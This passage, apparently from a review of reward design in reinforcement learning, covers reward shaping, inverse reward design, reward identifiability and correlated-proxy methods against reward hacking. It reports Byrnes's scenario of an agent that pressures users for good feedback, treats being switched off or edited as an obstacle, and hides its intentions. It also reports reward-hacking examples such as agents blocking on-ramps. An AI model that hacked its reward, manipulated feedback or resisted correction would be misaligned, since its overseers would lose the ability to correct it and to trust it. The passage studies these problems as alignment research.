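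However, the pebble example concerns only what the agent becomes able to do. If many rewards lead to the same abilities, those abilities do not guarantee that the agent's goal is a good one. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles could become extremely capable and still not be the helpful assistant its designer wanted.

Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, replies that for now the reward comes from people. They also decide which problem is worth solving, choose the states and actions, select the learning method, judge whether the agent is ready to use, and maintain it afterwards. Each choice can make the agent fail. For example, if the list of actions is too short, the best behaviour may be impossible, and if the actions are too detailed, the agent has to learn things a person could easily have supplied.

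Taylor describes current practice well. People wrote Eureka's metrics, and people at OpenAI had to notice the goblins. But Taylor combines two claims. The first, that people define the task, is compatible with *Reward is enough*, which starts from a given reward. The second is that agents learn better with human help along the way. Whether they do depends on the task and the help, as the students' Super Mario rewards showed. Taylor also accepts that agents might one day find tasks for themselves.

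In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) say more than the earlier paper about where rewards could come from. They object to training in which a person judges an agent's action before its results are known, because the agent cannot discover a strategy that the judge underrates. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure the action's consequences. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which an expert reading the recipe can only predict. For a science agent, the reward might be the measured strength of a new material.

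The user would still set the goal. If a user asks to become fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, then adjust the combination as the user reports being more or less satisfied. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels, with user feedback at the top and measured signals below. It has the same structure as the optimal reward problem, with the user's feedback in place of the fitness function. A small amount of human judgment could then direct a large amount of independent learning. The idea is now more than a proposal. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence.

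Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that measuring a consequence does not make it the right thing to maximise. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he imagines an agent that raises a user's step count by attaching the step tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. Adding user feedback does not remove the problem, because the agent could pressure the user into giving good feedback.

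Silver and Sutton acknowledge that rewards will sometimes be wrong, and propose correcting them by trial and error before the damage becomes serious. Designers have dealt with most of the failures in simulated tasks this way. Byrnes agrees that the method works today, but argues that it will fail once an agent can plan well enough to anticipate the correction. Such an agent could treat being switched off or edited as an obstacle to its goal, and hide its intentions until people could no longer intervene.

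Byrnes supports this with reasoning, not an experiment, and is more certain than the argument alone can justify that such agents would be indifferent to people. The narrower objection is harder to answer. Two-level optimisation relies on honest feedback at the top level, but the agent's actions affect the person who gives it. *Experience Is More Than Reward* points out that the proposal also leaves open which signal should prevail when two conflict. For example, a user who wants to be fitter may sleep less to exercise more, and no measurement can settle how much lost sleep the extra exercise is worth.

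### Autonomy of means and autonomy of ends

These disputes involve two kinds of autonomy. Autonomy of means is the agent's freedom to work out how to reach a goal, and autonomy of ends is its freedom to decide which goal to pursue. Shaping affects them differently depending on its form.

Suppose a designer knows a 12-step route to a goal over a bridge but does not know about an 8-step shortcut. Reaching the goal earns 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Without shaping, the bridge route is worth 0.895 and the shortcut 0.932. The designer adds a one-time bonus of 0.1 for crossing the bridge, which the agent does on its sixth step. The bridge route is then worth 0.990, so even an agent that knows about the shortcut will take the longer route.

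The bonus restricts how the agent reaches the goal, because the agent loses reward by taking a better route than the designer's. It also makes crossing the bridge a goal in itself, so the agent will still cross it in every episode if someone removes the original goal.

If the designer instead gives the states near the bridge a high potential, the values of both routes from the start change by the same amount, so the shortcut's value stays 0.037 higher. An agent that explores enough can discover that the shortcut is better and switch to it. If the goal disappears, the potential gives the agent no lasting reason to cross the bridge. In the limit of unlimited learning, then, the potential doesn't restrict which route the agent can use or change the goal set by the task reward.

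Real training stops long before that limit. An agent with the bridge potential might never try the shortcut, just as Jeon and colleagues' humanoid kept the straight legs that its potential had encouraged. So a potential reduces autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense until experience overrides it. A behaviour bonus reduces autonomy as long as it stays in the reward, because more experience makes the agent better at earning the bonus.

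An internal reward that differs from the designer's goal does not give the agent autonomy of ends either. The agent in the boxes experiment pursued a reward that differed from its fitness, but the search had selected that reward. If the food had never arrived, the agent would have kept opening empty boxes, much like the dung beetle. The knowledge in its reward came from thousands of earlier simulated lives rather than its own experience.

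Curiosity brings an agent a little closer to autonomy, because what the agent seeks depends on what it has already learned, so two curious agents with different experiences may head for different places. But the designer chose to reward novelty, and an agent in front of a noisy screen cannot decide that novelty is not worth pursuing. Silver and Sutton's proposal could give an agent more influence over its goals, since the user's feedback changes the reward and the agent can affect that feedback. Byrnes objects largely because the agent would have this influence without anyone intending it.

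More autonomy of means is not always better. The agents in the lava maze had to die to learn what lava does, and learning that way is acceptable in a simulator but not in a real car. Designers also have good reasons to care how an agent reaches its goal. Without the reward that protected the babies, Wu and Lin's robot would have had more freedom, including the freedom to disturb them. Silver and Sutton themselves warn that agents may be harder to understand if they move away from human ways of thinking, and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods.

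The case for restricting an agent's choice of ends is usually stronger than the case for restricting its choice of means. Someone who asks for help with Spanish does not want the agent to decide that pebbles matter more. But controlling an agent's ends tightly through its reward is also dangerous, as Byrnes describes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. If training keeps adjusting the agent's desires to fit the reward, the agent may come to want to exploit the reward's loopholes. If training stops adjusting them early, its desires may depend on accidents of its early experience or extend to new situations in unexpected ways. Giving the agent more freedom to form its own ends would reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

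## Reading a written reward as evidence of what its author wanted

Nearly all the agents described so far pursued the reward they received, whatever its designer had meant by it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an agent should instead treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. A designer usually writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it works in them. In other situations, the reward may be very weak evidence of what the designer wants.

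"Inverse Reward Design" calls the written reward a proxy, to distinguish it from the designer's true objective. The agent infers which true objectives would have made this proxy a good choice in the training environment.

### A robot that has never seen lava

In their main example, an engineer builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The engineer expects only grass and dirt and never thinks about lava. The reward program still gives lava some value, perhaps zero, and a robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive into the lava.

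Suppose the true reward for a route is w·φ, where φ counts the squares of each terrain and w gives a value to each terrain. Let φ̃ be the average counts for a robot that follows the proxy w̃ in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer with the true objective w writes the proxy w̃ with probability

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃).

Here β measures how reliably the designer picks a good proxy. At β = 0 the designer picks at random. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible objective:

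P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of the objective w before the robot sees the proxy. Z(w) sums the exponential over every proxy the designer could have written, so an objective does not become more probable just because it scores all routes highly.

In a small version of the problem, the robot can reach the target during training by crossing either eight squares of dirt or four of grass. The designer writes −1 for dirt, −3 for grass and 0 for lava, so the robot takes the dirt route. Suppose that half of the possible proxies lead to the dirt route and half to the grass route, that β = 1, and that the robot considers four objectives equally likely at first. The last two columns show a later choice between crossing two squares of lava and going around on dirt.

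| Possible objective | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Probability given the proxy | Two lava squares | Eight dirt squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | −1 | −3 | 0 | 33.1% | 0 | −8 |
| Lava is harmful | −1 | −3 | −10 | 33.1% | −20 | −8 |
| Lava is valuable | −1 | −3 | 10 | 33.1% | 20 | −8 |
| Grass is as good as dirt | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.6% | 0 | −8 |

The fourth objective is unlikely because a designer with that objective would have preferred the shorter grass route. The first three are equally likely because they differ only in their reward for lava, and there was no lava in training.

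A robot that knows these probabilities but maximises the average reward still drives through the lava, because the lava route is worth 0 on average and the dirt route −8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the dirt route, at −8 compared with −20 for the lava. The drawback is that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They suggest that it could ask the designer.

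### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They counted how many runs entered lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. A second version imitated reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching classifications for every square in training, but on the test maps one classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. A proxy reward that relies on either sensor works equally well in training, so a cautious robot heads for a target that both sensors identify.

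In the harder versions, the robot saw 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a different distribution for each terrain. The intended rewards were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The researchers either fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of these terrains or trained a classifier to label each square first.

The inferring robot reliably avoided lava in the simple versions, and results with the fitted reward were similar. All methods did much worse with the classifier, which could label lava as the target before the robot began its inference.

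The robot planned for the worst case among a sample of likely objectives. Picking the worst objective separately at each step was safer than picking one for the whole route, because otherwise a single sampled objective had to penalise every dangerous terrain at once.

The experiments are a limited test of the central assumption, because the researchers chose the proxy rewards themselves or drew them at random. They did not ask people to write rewards and check whether the mistakes people made fitted the model.

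### What shaping hides

Adding a potential-based term to the proxy does not change how the robot behaves in training, because such a term leaves the best policy unchanged. The inference depends on the proxy only through that behaviour, so this kind of guidance rightly has no effect on the result.

Behaviour cannot show whether the true objective contains a potential-based term. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that demonstrations in one fixed environment do not determine potential-based terms or the rewards in parts of the environment that the demonstrator never visits.

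Jenner and colleagues treat these hidden shaping terms as the gradient, or slope, of the potential. In physics, a force that comes from a potential has zero "curl", which roughly means that it does not push anything round in circles. Their version of curl compares the total discounted rewards along two two-step routes with the same start and end. If the totals differ, the reward is not purely potential-based.

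For example, a bonus of 0.1 for every step to the right on a grid gives 0.1 for going right and back, but nothing for going up and back down. Both routes end where they started, so the bonus fails the test. A reward that passes for every pair of two-step routes with the same start and end must be potential-based, provided that any two first steps from a state can lead to a common state on the second step.

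Jenner and colleagues also show how to remove the potential from a reward. Among rewards that differ only by a potential, exactly one has zero "divergence", meaning that the reward on steps out of each state balances the discounted reward on steps into it. Researchers can compare these zero-divergence versions to check whether two rewards differ by more than a potential. Choosing the zero-divergence version is a convention, though, and is not evidence of which version the designer had in mind.

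### What different kinds of data can identify

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what a learner could determine from unlimited data of various kinds. The table gives some of their results for a single environment.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
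| Choices by a person who makes worse choices less often | Potential-based terms, and changes that cancel on average over an action's outcomes |
| Exact returns of whole episodes | Potential-based terms with zero potential at the start, and steps no episode can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential-based terms with equal potential at every start, and steps no episode can reach |
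| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

Choices between fragments reveal a potential because its terms do not cancel over a single step. In the corridor of eleven cells, with γ = 0.9 and a potential equal to the cell number, the steps from cell 0 to 1 and from cell 8 to 9 both earn nothing under the task reward. With shaping, they earn 0.9 and 0.1. In Skalse and colleagues' model, with the noise setting at 1, a person choosing between these two steps would pick each half the time if they cared only about the goal. Someone whose true objective was the shaped reward would pick the first step 69% of the time.

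Noise in a person's choices makes comparisons more informative here, because the error rate shows how much better one option is. A person who never made mistakes would always choose the better option, whether it was better by 1 or by 2. In the noisy model, the person chooses it 73% of the time when it is better by 1 and 88% of the time when it is better by 2.

Real people may not judge fragments this way. The experts Booth and colleagues studied tended to judge how good a state was, and someone who does that might prefer a step near the goal even if it earns no reward. The data would then contain something like a potential that the person never meant to include in the objective.

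### When the environment changes

Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the agent stays in the same environment, because the rewards that fit the data usually have the same best policy. The ambiguity can matter a great deal when the environment changes.

In a corridor with the goal six steps away, an agent receives −1 per step and 100 for reaching the goal. At γ = 0.99, the flat bonus of 3 for each forward step is harmless, because going straight to the goal is worth about 107 and stepping back and forth forever is worth about 51. But if someone installs a conveyor belt that carries the agent from cell 5 back to the start in one step, repeatedly walking to the belt and riding it back is worth about 151, so the best policy no longer reaches the goal.

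If the designer instead uses a potential equal to 3 times the cell number, and zero at the goal, the agent loses the 15 it had built up when it rides the belt. Going to the goal is then worth about 89 and circling −100, the same as without shaping, and the designer does not need to know about the belt to get this result.

A potential-based term loses this protection if a learner records it as a reward for actions. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) identified this problem in programs that learn rewards from demonstrations, in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose such a program learns the corridor reward with V* as the potential. Pressing the right button earns 0 in every cell, and pressing the left button earns less. If someone then swaps the buttons, the agent has to press left to reach the goal, but the recorded reward still penalises pressing left.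 The agent maximises that reward by always pressing right, which now keeps it at the wrong end.

Fu and colleagues' solution is to learn two functions, a reward g(s) that depends only on the state and a potential h(s), and to combine them as

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

After training, the method keeps the learned reward g and discards the shaping term h. If the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic, g matches the true reward up to a constant, and h matches the optimal value function V* up to a constant. Rewards learned this way led to good behaviour in altered environments where simpler methods failed. But a reward that depends only on the state cannot penalise particular actions.

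Skalse and colleagues found a worse problem when the learned reward can depend on an action's outcome. On a floor where a robot slips on half its steps, a learned reward could wrongly give 1 for a slip and −1 for a firm step. These average zero, so behaviour on that floor would not reveal the mistake. On a floor where the robot slips 90% of the time, the same reward averages 0.8 per step. They proved that wherever the outcome probabilities change, the learned reward for an action can have any average value.

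Another remedy is to watch the same expert in several environments, since a reward that explains the expert's behaviour in one may fail in another. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses the environment likely to reveal the most about the reward. Given 100 small mazes, it learned as much from 20 demonstrations as a program that went through the mazes one after another learned from 100.

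The learner often chose mazes with no solution. When the expert could not reach any goal but had room to move, it moved at random, which showed that no ordinary cell was worth more than another. However, the expert was a program, and the learner was given the degree of randomness in its choices. Choosing among the available environments also cannot recover any part of the reward that none of them reveals.

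### When the designer is wrong

Inverse reward design assumes that the proxy worked reasonably well in training. The faulty rewards in the driving papers and in Booth and colleagues' study make this doubtful. Applying the method to Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle reward, which leads to riding in circles, would produce the inference that the designers probably wanted the bicycle to ride in circles.

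One reply is to lower β, so that the agent treats the proxy as weaker evidence of what the designer wanted. In the lava example, reducing β from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability that grass is as good as dirt from 0.6% to about 18%. The agent is then less likely to be confidently wrong, but it also learns less from a proxy that was right, and it still has no way to find out what the designer wanted.

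Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, supplement the written reward with human feedback. They note that their test tasks violate the assumption that the proxy is nearly optimal. Their method trains an agent on the proxy, asks a person to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, and learns a correction to add to the proxy. When the person's judgement contradicts the proxy, the method favours lowering the reward for the worse behaviour over raising it for the better one, on the theory that most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too high. It needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

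*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) objects that there may be no single true reward to infer. In its example, a robot can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the designer has mixed them up. Any reward that looks right to the designer therefore sends the robot to the wrong state. The paper proposes inferring which states the designer expects the robot to visit or avoid.

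The example depends on attaching the reward to the switches, because rewards in its model depend on a state and an action, and the robot takes no action after it arrives. A reward for arriving in the safe state would work under both the designer's beliefs and the real wiring. Still, the objection shows that inverse reward design requires a competent designer and either a designer who understands the training environment or an agent that knows what the designer believed about it.

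The inference also takes a lot of computation, because calculating Z(w) exactly means working out how the robot would behave under every proxy the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two shortcuts. One uses a random sample of proxies. The other solves the training task once with the actual proxy and treats the resulting behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times. Even with these shortcuts, they tested the method only on small maps with linear rewards.

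A mistake in the choice of candidate objectives is harder to fix, because the agent cannot infer an objective that is not among them. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values, a linear reward probably could not express what the designer wanted. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows the possible objectives to differ from the rewards a designer could write, but the agent must still be given both sets. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) found that some mistakes about the designer's options were very harmful, while others caused no loss on average.

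### Proxies that work only under ordinary behaviour

More recent work often doesn't use a list of candidate objectives. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes only that the proxy correlates with the true reward across the states and actions of a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. It defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the base policy gets.

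In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the true aim is to shorten everyone's journey. An agent trained to maximise average speed instead learned to block the on-ramps, so cars on the motorway sped up while those on the ramps waited indefinitely. Average speed seems a reasonable proxy because traffic usually flows well when cars move fast. Human drivers almost never block on-ramps, so the problem did not show up in the correlation between speed and journey time under normal driving.

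Their remedy is to penalise the agent for spending time in situations that are rare under the base policy. It maximises

J(proxy) − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where J is the average discounted reward, r is the correlation and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. χ² measures how far the agent's mix of states and actions departs from the ordinary one. Suppose r = 0.6 and the agent spends 20% of its time in a situation that normally takes up 2%. If its behaviour is otherwise ordinary, the penalty is about 1.0σ. If the situation normally takes up 0.2%, the penalty is about 3.5σ. They proved that if the gain in proxy reward exceeds the penalty, the true reward has also improved.

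The table shows the true reward in their five tests. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy with penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

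The penalty on unusual situations prevented reward hacking in every test and beat the base policy, though only slightly for pandemic restrictions, where the proxy left out political costs. Chatbot developers usually penalise unusual actions instead, which did not improve on the base policy in the glucose test. Giving slightly less insulin at each step looks like ordinary treatment, but it can eventually take a patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

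These results depend on the best penalty strength, which the researchers chose using the true reward. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out that a designer could not do this in practice. Their agent maximises its return under the worst reward that still has correlation r with the proxy, much as the cautious robot in Lavaland plans for the worst objective. The agent did better than the earlier method in the worst case and stayed competitive on the true reward. But someone still has to choose r, and Liu, Sun and Zheng know of no principled way to do so. If r is too low, the agent may become so cautious that it achieves little.

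A proxy can also be inaccurate and still help an agent learn. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can get stuck for a long time on mediocre answers. Giving those answers less reward than they deserve can speed up learning by steering the agent away from them, even though the reward is then an inaccurate statement of the designer's aim.

The same distinction causes a problem for the definition of a correlated proxy. In the corridor of eleven cells, with the cell number again as the potential, zero potential at the goal and γ = 0.9, the final step earns 1 − 9 = −8, while every earlier forward step earns between 0.1 and 0.9. For an agent that walks straight to the goal, the correlation between this shaped reward and the task reward is about −0.98. The shaped reward is therefore not a proxy under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, yet optimising it is safe because it has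 the same best policy as the task reward. The definition could instead treat rewards that differ only by a potential as identical, by first removing the potential from both rewards with Jenner and colleagues' method and then requiring a correlation between what remains.
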